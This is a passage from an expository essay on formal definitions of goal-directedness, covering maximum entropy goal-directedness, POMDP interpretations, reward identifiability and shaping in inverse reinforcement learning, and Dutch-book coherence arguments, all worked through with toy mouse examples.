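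MEG<sub>U</sub>(π) = max<sub>p</sub> E<sub>π</sub> [ Σ<sub>t</sub> ( log p(d<sub>t</sub> | s<sub>t</sub>) − log (1/n<sub>t</sub>) ) ]

Here π is the system's policy and U is the utility function. The maximum runs over the maximally random policies p just described. At decision t, the system observes s<sub>t</sub> and chooses d<sub>t</sub> from n<sub>t</sub> options. E<sub>π</sub> averages over what happens when the system follows π.

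The paper's example is a mouse in the middle of a short corridor, with cheese to its left or right with equal probability. The mouse can tell where the cheese is and goes towards it with probability 0.8. The utility function gives +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it, so the mouse's average utility is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. With a single decision, the maximally random policies choose each option with a probability proportional to e<sup>βu</sup>, where u is the option's expected utility and β is the agent's rationality. If β is zero, the choice is random, and if β is very large, the agent nearly always takes the better option. β = log 2 predicts the mouse's behaviour best, since it makes the probability of going to the cheese 2 / (2 + ½) = 0.8.

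This policy predicts the mouse's choice with an average log-probability of 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or −0.50, using natural logarithms. Guessing left or right at random gives log ½, or −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. If a mouse always goes to the cheese, a policy with unlimited β predicts it perfectly, with a log-probability of 0, and the score is 0.69.

Doubling all the utilities, or adding a constant to them, leaves the score unchanged, as it should, because the preferences stay the same. Some earlier methods lack this property because they keep β fixed. With β set to 1, the prediction for the mouse that always takes the cheese has a log-probability of −0.13, and doubling the utilities raises it to −0.018, even though the mouse wants the cheese no more than before. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by letting β vary, so doubling the utilities just halves the best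 value of β.

The score is never below zero, which is what a completely random system gets. Its upper limit is the sum of log n<sub>t</sub> over all the decisions, and a system reaches this limit if its policy is the only optimal one. For the mouse, the limit is log 2, or 0.69. Larger problems have higher limits because they give a system more opportunities to show that it is not acting at random. In the maze, six moves with four options each allow a score of up to 6 log 4, or about 8.3, and both programs reach it for the goal of being at the exit after six moves. This is also the logarithm of the 4,096 in the earlier calculation. The agent description in that calculation had to specify one goal out of eight, but this score does not count the information needed to choose the goal.

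A system that cannot affect a utility function always scores zero for it. If the utility depends only on tomorrow's weather, for example, every policy the mouse could follow earns the same average utility. The most random policy that earns it is pure guessing, which by definition does no better than chance.

A mouse that goes to the cheese with probability 0.2 also scores 0.19, and one that always avoids it scores 0.69, because a negative β predicts these mice just as well as a positive β predicts mice that seek the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that the score measures how unlikely it is that a system's performance on a utility function is an accident, and missing the cheese every time is no more likely to be an accident than finding it every time. They add that anyone who wants to count avoidance as negative can attach a minus sign whenever a system does worse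 than chance. Without the minus sign, the score would stay at 0.69 even if retraining turned a mouse that always seeks cheese into one that always avoids it.

### How the score depends on the candidate goals

An observer may suspect that a system has a goal without knowing which one. MacDermott and colleagues allow for this by taking the highest score over a class of utility functions. They tested the method in CliffWorld, a grid of four rows and ten columns. An agent must get from the top left corner to the top right without stepping onto the cliff along the top row, while wind sometimes blows it one square upwards. Measured against the environment's actual reward, an optimal agent scored 37.8. When the researchers extended the goal from one square to a region four squares long, an optimal agent's score fell to 18.9. The score fell because more policies succeed at an easier task, which makes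 success weaker evidence that a system is pursuing the goal.

They also trained a small neural network to find a utility function that fitted the agent's behaviour especially well. The score for this function stayed between 32 and 36 however large the goal region was. The optimal agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted its path better than one that rewarded every square in the region. The search may not find the best function, so its result is only a lower bound. With a single goal square it reached 34.3, less than the 37.8 for the known reward.

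In another experiment, the agent made a random mistake on about a tenth of its moves. It scored only 2.4 for the true reward, although the fitted utility function still scored 26.1. A likely reason is that the maximally random policies make fewer errors where errors lose more reward, while this agent erred as often beside the cliff as anywhere else. A maximally random policy that earned as little reward as the agent would have to be much more random than the agent was, so it would predict the agent's moves badly. An agent can therefore have a goal and still score low because it makes the wrong sort of mistakes.

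It can also mean that the agent lacks ability. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* describes a later method by Everitt and colleagues that tries to separate the two. The tester uses controlled tasks to estimate what a system can do, then works out the best it could achieve with those abilities and compares this with what it actually does.

The choice of variables matters even more than the choice of utility function. If the utility function can depend directly on the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because it perfectly achieves the empty goal of doing whatever it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore leave the actions out and consider only their effects, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese. They note that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes would tell us little. But if the observer leaves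 out the variable the system is pursuing, the score may be misleadingly low. *The Veto Variable* (2026) accepts that the measure is relative to the candidate objectives, and considers it an advantage that the measure makes this interpretation explicit.

An observer also cannot separate some means from ends. Sometimes a system's decisions affect a target only through an intermediate variable, as when a mouse can get cheese only by standing at the end of a corridor. MacDermott and colleagues prove that such a system scores at least as high on goal-directedness towards the intermediate variable as towards the target, if the observer uses the best utility function over each. The mouse is therefore at least as goal-directed towards its position as towards the cheese. This lets an observer find evidence of a distant goal without waiting to see whether the system achieves it.

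The score describes behaviour under the conditions in which it was measured, and implies none of the three kinds of stability. A mouse that makes ten separate choices, going towards the cheese in the first eight and away from it in the last two, scores about 1.9. That is exactly the same as the score for ten choices by a mouse that goes to the cheese with probability 0.8 every time. An observer therefore cannot use the score to distinguish a mouse that lost its goal near the end from one that was a little unreliable throughout. Scoring the first eight choices and the last two separately would not help unless the observer also recorded whether the mouse did better or worse than chance.

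The score can also change in new situations. MacDermott and colleagues point out that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if their first actions differ and lead them to different parts of the environment. They suggest changing the environment and measuring again, to separate true goals from those that merely happened to fit, but they leave this to future work. Such a test would show whether a goal is stable across situations, but only for the changes tried.

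### Reading internal states as beliefs

A mouse that wants cheese but always mistakes left for right makes the same moves as a mouse that avoids cheese, so an observer who sees only the moves cannot tell them apart. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* cites proofs that differences between an agent's model of the world and the world itself strictly limit what anyone can infer about its goals. In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) include the agent's beliefs in their definition and look for those beliefs inside the system.

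They consider machines that have an internal state, receive an input at each step, move to a new state and produce an output that depends on the state alone. The observer interprets such a machine by pairing it with a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a decision problem in which an agent gets only indirect clues about the state of the world and earns rewards that depend on that hidden state and on its own actions.

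The part about beliefs comes from *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021). One of its examples is a machine that counts two kinds of input, which we can call heads and tails. An observer can read each pair of counts as a belief about how biased a coin is. If the starting state stands for complete ignorance, three heads and one tail stand for a belief that gives the next toss a 2/3 chance of heads. One more head raises this to 5/7. Bayes' rule requires this change, so the interpretation is consistent, even though the machine only counts.

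Biehl and Virgo add goals and actions. They say that an observer can interpret a machine as solving a POMDP if there is a map from its internal states to beliefs about the hidden state that meets two conditions:

1. When an input moves the machine from one state to another, the belief assigned to the new state is what Bayes' rule gives for the old belief and that input.
2. In every state, the machine's output is the optimal action for the belief assigned to that state.

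They show that such machines exist by building one from a decision problem that Sondik solved in 1978. The machine's state is a number between 0 and 1, which the observer reads as the probability that the hidden state is "1" rather than "2". The machine outputs 1 if the number is below 0.1188, and 2 otherwise. Starting from 0.5, an input of "2" lowers the number to 0.12, and a second lowers it to about 0.105, so the output changes from 2 to 1. Each update follows Bayes' rule, and Sondik had already shown that switching at this threshold is optimal.

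The machine in Sondik's problem neither contains the reward nor receives it. On this interpretation, its states encode beliefs, while its goal remains implicit. The behavioural definitions compare how well different hypotheses predict a system, whereas Biehl and Virgo test whether what happens inside the machine is consistent with a given combination of beliefs and goal. Their test requires the observer to know how the machine works inside, which they admit is a strong assumption. It also allows no approximation, so a machine that updates its beliefs slightly wrongly fails completely. Under a behavioural definition, a mouse that goes to the cheese four times out of five still scores 0.19.

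The table program from the maze can meet both conditions if its internal state records the current square. The observer interprets each state as the program's certainty that it is in that square, treats the original maze as its model of the world, and assigns it a reward for reaching the exit, with sooner being better. Every move in the table is then optimal. So although this approach involves looking inside the system, it still does not require an explicitly represented goal.

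If an interpretation of this kind fits a machine, it assigns the machine the same goal in every internal state and after every input the interpretation allows. The goal therefore cannot drift during a run of any length. This follows from the definition, because a machine whose goal drifted would not fit the interpretation. It might still fit a more complicated one, such as one in which the rewards change after a certain time.

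Under this definition, a machine keeps its goal when somebody moves it to a new environment, because whether an interpretation fits depends only on the machine and not on its actual surroundings. If the machine then fails, the observer can attribute the failure to false beliefs. The table program, for example, pushes forever against a newly built wall. If the observer assumes the program has a model of the maze in which every move succeeds, staying in the same square is an impossible input, and the definition doesn't constrain what the program does next. But the observer could instead choose a model in which any move has a small chance of failing, whatever happened before. The program then believes each time that its next push will probably work, so pushing is optimal. On this interpretation, it still has the goal of reaching the exit, although the goal no longer helps predict where it will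 end up.

The definition does not cover changes to a machine. Retraining produces a different machine, so the observer has to check again whether the old interpretation fits. Biehl and Virgo also ignore how a machine came to exist, so the definition does not depend on the purpose it was built for.

The observer chooses more here than in the behavioural definitions, including the machine's whole picture of the world. A later paper, *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025), lists three choices: where the system ends and its environment begins, what the system is trying to do, and how it is supposed to be doing it. The paper proves that an observer can attribute beliefs about the environment to any system that reliably keeps things within the limits the observer has set. This includes a doorstop, though its "belief" is trivial and never changes because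 it has only one internal state.

Ignoring internal states again doesn't make the test any stricter. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) ask only whether a system's behaviour is optimal for some combination of a goal and a supposed environment. They prove that every system passes this test, and that most do so for many such combinations.

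## Proofs and arguments that many goals fit one behaviour

It matters that many goals fit one system because those goals often lead to different actions. Suppose that a mouse lives in a five-by-five grid and the cheese is always in the top right-hand corner. Wherever we put the mouse down, it takes a shortest path to the corner and eats. "Reach the cheese" and "reach the top right-hand corner" predict the same journey from each of the other 24 squares, so a thousand more trials would not favour either goal. Maximum entropy goal-directedness gives the two goals equal scores. The goals predict different journeys only when somebody moves the cheese, as researchers have done with neural networks trained in mazes.

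One such test still leaves many rules that fit the mouse's behaviour. Suppose that the square the mouse heads for depends only on where the cheese is. A rule assigns a target to each of the 25 squares where the cheese could lie, so there are 25<sup>25</sup> possible rules. The trials with the cheese in the corner leave 25<sup>24</sup> of them, which is more than 10<sup>33</sup>, and each test with the cheese in a new position divides that number by 25. Testing all 25 positions would leave a single rule. Even then, as with the agent trained on red doors, we would not know whether the mouse wants cheese or anything yellow. In practice we would stop after two or three tests, because "follow the cheese" is far simpler than the other rules that remain.

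More trials can in principle reduce doubts of this kind. But McGregor and colleagues assume an observer who already knows what the system would do after every possible series of inputs, and even this observer cannot settle on one goal.

### Goals joined to imagined worlds

Their proofs use a teleo-environment. Like an ordinary environment, it receives the system's actions and returns sensor readings, but it also has a success signal that the system never sees. The observer attributes to the system the goal of maximising the probability that success occurs at least once. For the mouse, a natural choice is a grid in which success occurs when the mouse eats the cheese. The teleo-environment represents the world the mouse supposedly believes it is in, which may be nothing like the real one. It fits the mouse if no other policy would have a higher probability of success there than the mouse's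 own.

A teleo-environment in which success never occurs fits every system, because all policies are equally optimal when each has zero probability of success. This interpretation is useless because it predicts nothing.

We might try to exclude such cases by requiring that the system's policy be the only optimal one. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, prove that a policy can meet this requirement if and only if it is deterministic, meaning that it never chooses at random. For any deterministic policy, they construct an environment with random sensor readings, where success occurs with probability 3/4 at each step as long as the system has made exactly the moves that the policy prescribes. After any other move, success is impossible. A system that follows the policy is certain to succeed eventually, while one that always departs from it at the third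 move has only three chances and fails with probability (1/4)<sup>3</sup>, or 1/64. The requirement therefore doesn't exclude a mouse that runs in circles by a deterministic policy, because that policy is the only optimal one in an environment that rewards exactly those movements.

A mouse that tosses a coin to choose between left and right cannot meet the requirement. Its probability of success is the average of the probabilities for a mouse that goes left and a mouse that goes right, so at least one of those does as well as the coin-tosser. The result changes if we compare only systems with limited memory. For example, suppose a driver has to take the second exit from a motorway but cannot remember whether he has passed any. If he continues at each exit with probability p, he succeeds with probability p(1 − p). This is highest when p is 1/2, so a driver without this memory does best by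 tossing a coin at each exit.

Given these results, an observer who knows a teleo-environment with a single best policy can work out exactly how an optimal system behaves. She cannot identify the teleo-environment from the policy, though, because many others have the same best policy, and these can attribute very different worlds and goals to the system.

McGregor and colleagues think their results call into question whether anyone can distinguish agents from other systems by behaviour, as Orseau and colleagues tried to do. The challenge is serious for a definition based only on whether behaviour is optimal for something, but weaker against Orseau and colleagues' method, which also takes into account how much the observer has to specify. The testing environment contains a complete copy of the policy, so a description that includes it is no shorter than describing the system as a device. McGregor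 and colleagues doubt that explaining a real agent by such a belief would often be fruitful, and they say their framework has no way yet to rank attributions.

If a teleo-environment fits a system at the start of a run, an updated version fits it after every later step. The update follows Bayes' rule, except that the observer must also assume that success has not yet occurred. Suppose that an agent has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding at the first step. If it succeeds, it enters room X, where action A would bring a second success. Otherwise it enters room Y, where action B would bring its first. It cannot tell the rooms apart. Its best choice is B, because only the first success counts. An observer who arrived at the second step and used only these odds might expect A and wrongly conclude that the agent had lost its goal.

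### Different rewards in a known world

Research on inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that the observer knows how the environment works, so the observer can't invent both a goal and a world to explain the agent's behaviour. The observer tries to infer only the agent's reward function, which gives a number to each step. The agent maximizes the sum of these numbers, with later rewards multiplied by a discount factor γ for each step of delay.

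Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) describes the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. This set always includes the function that assigns zero reward to everything, since every policy is optimal under it. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch's *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* starts from the fact that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not determine the reward.

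Excluding the zero reward would leave many others, and a technique called reward shaping shows how to construct them. Choose any function Φ, called a potential, that gives each state a number, with zero for the states in which a run ends. Then replace the reward R for moving from state s to state s′ with

R′(s, s′) = R(s, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose a mouse can reach its cheese by a short route through square A or by a long route through squares B and C. The only reward is 10, for reaching the cheese, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. We choose a potential of 2 for the start, 0 for A, 10 for B, 20 for C and 0 for the cheese.

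| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Start to A | 0 | −2 |
| A to cheese | 10 | 10 |
| Start to B | 0 | 7 |
| B to C | 0 | 8 |
| C to cheese | 10 | −10 |

Under the original rewards, the short route is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 and the long route 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. Under the shaped rewards, the short route is worth −2 + 9 = 7 and the long route 7 + 7.2 − 8.1 = 6.1. Both totals fall by 2, so the short route is still better by 0.9. The fall equals the potential of the starting square, because the mouse gains every other square's potential on entering it and loses it on leaving. But anyone who read only the right-hand column would think the mouse liked B and C and hated reaching the cheese from C.

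Abel and Ho cite a 1999 result by Ng and colleagues that extra rewards must have this form, or they may change the optimal behaviour. They illustrate it with a marathon runner who motivates herself by wanting to beat the previous day's time. She also needs to dislike running slower than the day before. Otherwise her best strategy is to repeatedly slow down so that she can improve again.

When an action's result depends on chance, a different kind of change to the goal can leave behaviour the same. Suppose a lever delivers cheese half the time and an empty tray the other half, and the mouse can choose a biscuit worth 4 instead. If cheese is worth 10 and an empty tray 0, the lever is worth 5 on average, so the mouse pulls it. A mouse that values an empty tray at 10 and cheese at 0 also pulls the lever. Mathematicians call this change S′-redistribution, which moves reward between the possible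 results of an action while keeping the average the same.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) shows that these two changes, shaping and redistribution, account for all the ambiguity in the reward of a Boltzmann-rational agent if the observer knows the environment and how error-prone the agent is. Such an agent is less likely to make a mistake the more reward it would lose, like the maximally random policies in MacDermott and colleagues' score. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that a perfectly optimal agent's policy determines its reward up to any change that preserves the optimal actions.

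The mouse's mistakes can show how strongly it prefers one option to another. A perfect mouse chooses something worth 10 whether the alternative is worth 4 or 9. A Boltzmann-rational mouse with a rationality of 1 chooses wrongly about once in 400 trials when the alternative is worth 4, and more than once in four when it is worth 9. But the observer can infer the mouse's preferences from its mistakes only if she knows what kind of mistakes it makes.

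### Telling goals from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a pair (p, R). R is a reward function, and p is a planner, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy and includes all the person's skills and biases. A pair is compatible with the observed policy π if p(R) = π. Every reward function has a compatible planner, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce π.

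Four kinds of pair fit the mouse that always reaches its cheese:

- It wants cheese and plans well.
- It wants to avoid cheese and plans so badly that it always does the opposite of what would help.
- It wants nothing, and its planner produces these moves regardless.
- It wants only to make each move that it in fact makes, and it plans one move ahead.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity does not justify our usual explanation, that the mouse wants cheese and plans well. They measure the complexity of an object by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A short program can produce the policy from any compatible pair by applying p to R, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. The pairs in which the mouse wants nothing, or wants only to make the moves it makes, are close to this minimum because a program that produces the policy needs little extra code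 to produce them. A short program can also turn any pair (p, R) into (−p, −R), where −p is the planner that treats every reward as its negative. The pair in which the mouse wants cheese and plans well therefore has nearly the same complexity as the pair in which it wants to avoid cheese and plans terribly.

The correct explanation of a human's behaviour is probably much more complex than the simplest one. It has to specify, for example, how strongly an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is weaker for wine. Suppose a person's policy takes 1,000 bits to describe, a degenerate pair takes 1,020, and a sensible account of her goals and biases takes 1,100. If each extra bit halves an explanation's weight, the degenerate pair is favoured over the sensible account by 2<sup>80</sup> to 1.

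These numbers are only illustrative, and Armstrong and Mindermann offer this part of their argument as a conjecture. They also note that program length depends on the programming language, and that someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation was very short. The conjecture may well be false for a simple machine. The shortest description of how the searching program behaves in every possible maze may be the program itself, with its map, its search and its ten points for the exit. The sensible explanation would then be about as simple as the degenerate ones, but still no simpler than its opposite.

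The difference between opposite pairs matters when someone improves the planner. If a trainer corrected the second mouse's backward planning, the mouse would start to avoid cheese. The difference also matters to anyone who wants to help the agent. A helper who knows only the policy cannot rule out any reward function, and whatever she does, her loss under some reward function will be at least half the largest possible loss.

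Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that to infer goals from behaviour, an observer needs normative assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. Observation alone cannot supply these assumptions. People constantly judge one another's goals and mistakes, and often agree, so they must already share some of them. Goal attributions can therefore be reliable, but their reliability depends on whether the system resembles those for which the assumptions work.

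### Which computation a system performs

If behaviour does not identify a goal, we might look for the goal in the computation that produces the behaviour. The philosopher Hilary Putnam raised a difficulty for this approach in *Representation and Reality* (1988). He argued that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton, a simple kind of abstract computer.

We can match a rock with an automaton that has no inputs and alternates between states A and B. The rock's exact physical condition is always changing slightly, so if we watch it for seven minutes, we can number its conditions during those minutes 1 to 7. If we define A as "condition 1, 3, 5 or 7" and B as "condition 2, 4 or 6", the rock passes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A, as the automaton should. We could match the rock with one run of the searching program in the same way. If such a match were enough for the rock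 to count as performing the computation, every rock would have any goal that consisted in a system's computation.

David Chalmers replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that Putnam's definitions cover only what the rock happened to do. A system carries out a computation only if it *would* also have made the right transitions from other states and with other inputs. If a passer-by had warmed the rock, it would have entered a condition not on the list, and Putnam's definitions would imply nothing about A or B.

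Chalmers found that this requirement was still too weak for automata without inputs, because an object containing a clock and a dial could meet it. He therefore added that the computation's state must have several components, each corresponding to a different part of the system, and these parts must affect one another as the computation specifies. A rock fails this test because no part of it corresponds to a wall in the searching program's map. A computer running the program passes, because if an engineer changes one wall in the stored map, the scores of the routes through that wall change.

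Chalmers's conditions give a good answer to Putnam. Under them, it is a fact that the searching program compares routes and the table program does not, even when the two make the same moves. But the conditions don't identify a goal. McGregor and colleagues already assume an observer who knows exactly how the system would respond to other inputs, and many interpretations remain. Knowing the mechanism would not always help either. Even if an engineer established that a mouse-like robot computes the direction of the nearest yellow patch and steers towards it, people could still disagree about whether the robot's goal is cheese or yellow things.

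### How finely to describe a goal

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard collect many disagreements about which goal explains a behaviour. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece or any piece. It may want to eat the cheese now or secure it for later, and it may want the cheese itself or only to stop being hungry. In general, adding a condition to a goal described by a list of conditions gives another, more specific goal. For example, a tennis player who wants to win may or may not also want to win by a certain margin.

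Experimenters can test some of these differences, for instance by offering the mouse cream cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that experimenters cannot do this in general without precise definitions of the goals, which are impractical outside toy examples. They also think that a goal can depend on the system's surroundings. A mouse may be aware only of looking for something yellow when it is in fact looking for cheese, and an astronaut travelling to the Evening Star is travelling to Venus whether or not she knows it.

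It is also hard to identify a system's goal by looking inside it, because different mechanisms can pursue the same goal. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks that involved separating two clusters of points. They then trained linear and non-linear classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned, but neither kind did better than chance. They take this as a sign that networks do not encode goals directly, although they accept that the classifiers may have been unsuitable.

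The experiment is weak evidence about goals. The networks sorted points and did not act in an environment, and the two kinds could probably have been told apart by their answers to the same points. The failure shows that these classifiers could not tell them apart from a list of weights. Rajcic and Søgaard cite work on animals that is more relevant to implicit goals. El-Gaby and colleagues found brain activity in mice that tracks progress through a task, and Rajcic and Søgaard infer that the mice need not represent the goal itself.

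Rajcic and Søgaard conclude from this that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a measurement shows how well a system fits the researcher's chosen framework. They accept that such measurements can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and keep to suitable settings.

The results depend on the chosen framework, but that does not make them arbitrary. A train's speed also depends on the chosen frame of reference, so a passenger on another train and a person on the platform will measure different speeds. Within each frame the speed is a matter of fact, and a formula converts one measurement into the other. Similarly, once a researcher has specified what "follows the cheese" means and where the cheese may be put, whether the mouse follows the cheese there is also a matter of fact. For the comparison to hold fully, we would also need to know which descriptions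 of a goal are equivalent.

### Treating a goal as a class of descriptions

Abel and Ho distinguish the form of a goal from its meaning, as linguists do with sentences. "Rex chased the cat" and "The cat was chased by Rex" have different forms but the same meaning. Similarly, two reward functions with different numbers mean the same thing if they express the same preferences between policies. On this view, shaping changes only the form of a goal. The goal is what all the equivalent descriptions have in common, and having many descriptions is no more troubling than being able to give a distance in miles or kilometres.

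This solves part of the problem by explaining why we need not ask whether the mouse's reward for cheese is 10 or 20. But descriptions that are equivalent in one situation may not be equivalent in another. The table compares four changes to a goal that do not affect the mouse's behaviour at first. We assume that the mouse always takes the best action and that each change applies to every state.

| Change to the goal | After the cheese moves | After the odds of an action's results change | After the discount factor changes |
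|---|---|---|---|
| Double every reward | Same behaviour | Same behaviour | Same behaviour |
| Shape the rewards with a potential | Same behaviour | Same behaviour | May differ |
| Redistribute rewards between chance results | Same behaviour | May differ | Same behaviour |
| Reward the corner instead of the cheese | May differ | Same behaviour | Same behaviour |

In the lever example, if the odds change so that the lever delivers cheese nine times out of ten, it is worth 9 to the mouse that values cheese and 1 to the mouse that values an empty tray, so the second mouse switches to the biscuit. In the two-route example, suppose the discount factor γ falls from 0.9 to 0.5 and the reward numbers stay the same. Under the original rewards, the short route is worth 5 and the long route 2.5. Under the shaped rewards, the short route is worth 3 and the long route 8.5, so the mouse with those rewards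 now takes the long route.

An observer can therefore predict what a system will do in a new situation only as far as all the goals in the class lead to the same behaviour. Suppose the cheese has only ever been in the corner, so "reach the cheese" and "reach the corner" both fit what the mouse has done. The observer can predict that the mouse will find its way around a new wall, but not what it will do if the cheese moves. If the mouse then follows the cheese, the observer can drop "reach the corner". Stability across situations means that at least one of the original goals continues to fit, even if new behaviour rules out others.

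Watching a system in many environments can greatly narrow the range of goals that fit its behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result by Amin and Singh that optimal behaviour under every possible set of transitions leaves only harmless ambiguities, such as the scale of the rewards. The result covers rewards that depend only on the state and the action taken there. If a reward may also depend on the state the action leads to, shaping remains undetectable under every set of transitions. The result also assumes that the agent acts optimally, so it does not help to separate goals from mistakes.

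As with the behavioural definitions, the observer has to choose the candidate goals. If she admits all 25<sup>25</sup> rules for the mouse, some goal will fit whatever it does next, so she cannot use the class as a whole to predict what the mouse will do when the cheese is somewhere she has not tried. She may leave out the right goal if she admits too few. Abel and Ho report a theorem that rewards that depend only on the latest step cannot express some ways of dividing policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones.

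For example, suppose a mouse passes two junctions in every run and wants to turn the same way at both. Left-left and right-right should each earn more than left-right and right-left. But if each turn earns its own reward, the two good runs together contain the same four turns as the two bad runs, so they earn the same total and cannot both be better than the bad ones. If the mouse chooses left or right with equal probability at the first junction and repeats that choice at the second, an observer who considers only rewards for single turns will see no preference at either junction, although the mouse achieves its goal every time.

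Equivalent goals may also differ in what a system can do with them. Abel and Ho describe a rat that wants a large cheese and a small blue one in one situation, and the large cheese and a small pink one in another. If the rat averaged the two routes, it might walk straight to the large cheese and miss both small ones, but if it combined the goals before planning a route, it would collect all three. Combining goals is easier for a system that represents them separately from its routes, because a system that holds only the routes can combine only those.

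The class of rewards that fit a behaviour is least informative about whether a goal will stay stable when the system is modified. If a system stores its rewards, an engineer can look up which member of the class it contains and calculate the effect of a new discount factor or a better planner. A system with an implicit goal contains no particular member of the class, and the earlier comparison of the searching program with a complete table showed that the policy alone is not enough to predict what a modification will do.

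## What Dutch-book and money-pump arguments prove

An observer could rule out many candidate goals if she knew that an agent's beliefs and preferences had to fit together in certain ways. Philosophers defend such requirements with Dutch books, which concern degrees of belief, and money pumps, which concern preferences. Each is a series of deals that leads an agent who violates the requirements to a loss it could have foreseen.

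### Betting on rain and against it

Suppose a man is 60 per cent confident that it will rain tomorrow and also 60 per cent confident that it won't. A ticket that pays a dollar if it rains is worth 60 cents to him, and so is a ticket that pays a dollar if it stays dry. If a bookmaker sells him both at those prices, he pays $1.20 and gets back a dollar whatever the weather.

| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
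| Ticket on rain | gains 40 cents | loses 60 cents |
| Ticket on no rain | loses 60 cents | gains 40 cents |
| Total | loses 20 cents | loses 20 cents |

If the man had been only 40 per cent confident of each, the bookmaker would have bought the two tickets from him for 80 cents and collected a dollar.

Nobody can make a guaranteed profit from a man who is 60 per cent confident of rain and 40 per cent confident of no rain. By his own probabilities, every bet at his prices has an average payoff of zero, so any collection of such bets also averages zero and cannot lose in every case. Bruno de Finetti proved the general result that an agent's degrees of belief allow no Dutch book if and only if some probability measure agrees with all of them. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes using this result to test AI systems, and measures how bad a violation is by the largest guaranteed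 profit per dollar of stakes. For the first man this is 10 cents, because the bookmaker makes 20 cents on two one-dollar tickets.

The argument assumes that the man will buy or sell any ticket at a price equal to his confidence, whatever tickets he already holds. If he refuses to bet, he loses nothing, but his valuations still conflict, because the two tickets pay one dollar between them and he values them at 1.20 dollars. Avoiding this conflict doesn't make beliefs accurate. Someone who is 99 per cent confident of rain in the Sahara avoids it if he is 1 per cent confident of no rain.

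### Planning to change one's mind

A woman's beliefs can be consistent today and still expose her to a loss because of how she plans to change them. Suppose she is 60 per cent confident of rain tomorrow. Tonight she will look at a barometer, which she thinks is equally likely to rise or fall. If it falls, she will become 70 per cent confident of rain, and if it rises, 30 per cent. Her expected confidence tonight is therefore 50 per cent, ten points lower than now.

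Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*, call a way of predicting and updating coherent when the present prediction equals the expected future one. When the two differ, a bookmaker can construct a diachronic Dutch book, which is one whose bets take place at different times. Here he makes three trades with the woman, each at a price that she considers fair when she makes it:

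1. Today he sells her a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains, for 60 cents.
2. Today he also pays her 50 cents for a promise. Tonight she must pay him whatever she then thinks a rain ticket is worth.
3. Tonight he buys a rain ticket from her at her new price.

If the barometer falls, she pays him 70 cents to keep her promise and gets 70 cents for the ticket. If it rises, both payments are 30 cents. The ticket she bought and the ticket she sold then cancel out, so she has lost 10 cents whatever the barometer and the weather do.

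The loss grows with the size of the tickets, so Reason and colleagues add a rule that the woman must always have enough money to cover the most she could owe on everything she has sold, without counting what she has bought. They prove that her largest sure loss is then a fraction D/(1 + D) of her wealth, where D is the total variation distance between her present beliefs and the average of her expected future beliefs. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sets of beliefs give to any event.

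In this case D is 0.6 − 0.5, or 0.1, and the bound is 0.1/1.1, or one eleventh. If the woman starts with 100 dollars, the bookmaker gains most from tickets that pay 90.91 dollars. She loses a tenth of that, 9.09 dollars, and has 90.91 dollars left, which is what she could owe on the ticket she sells tonight. Even if D were 1, because she was certain of rain now and tonight would be certain of dry weather, she could lose at most half her money.

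No other set of trades at her prices produces a larger sure loss. Every trade is fair when she makes it, so a sure loss L can only come from the difference between the two valuations of what she trades today. L is therefore at most D times the gap between the best and worst payoffs of those contracts. The rule about covering debts limits this gap to 1 − L, as a fraction of her original wealth. So L ≤ D(1 − L), which gives L ≤ D/(1 + D). Without the rule, the bookmaker could increase the tickets and the loss indefinitely.

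A plan can have the right average and still expose the woman to a sure loss. Suppose she thinks today that rain is 80 per cent likely if the barometer falls and 40 per cent likely if it rises, but she plans to be 40 per cent confident after a fall and 80 per cent confident after a rise. Her plan averages 60 per cent, which matches her confidence today, so the three trades gain the bookmaker nothing. He can instead sell her a rain ticket for 80 cents, with a full refund if the barometer rises, and buy it back for 40 cents if the barometer falls. She loses 40 cents after a fall and nothing after a rise. If he also bets her 20 cents at even odds that the barometer will rise, she loses 20 cents either way.

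To avoid every book of this kind, she must adopt tonight the probability she now assigns to rain conditional on what she observes. Philosophers call this rule conditionalization. Thornley (2023) points out in *There are no coherence theorems* that Dutch books of either sort constrain only an agent's beliefs, not its preferences.

The fact that an incoherent agent would surely lose money to an imaginary bookmaker is also little evidence of how much incoherence harms it in practice. Reason and colleagues tested statistical models that update only approximately and use their predictions to choose which data to collect next. Incoherence often changed which data the models chose, but how much this hurt their performance depended mainly on how accurate their predictions were.

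### Preferences that run in a circle

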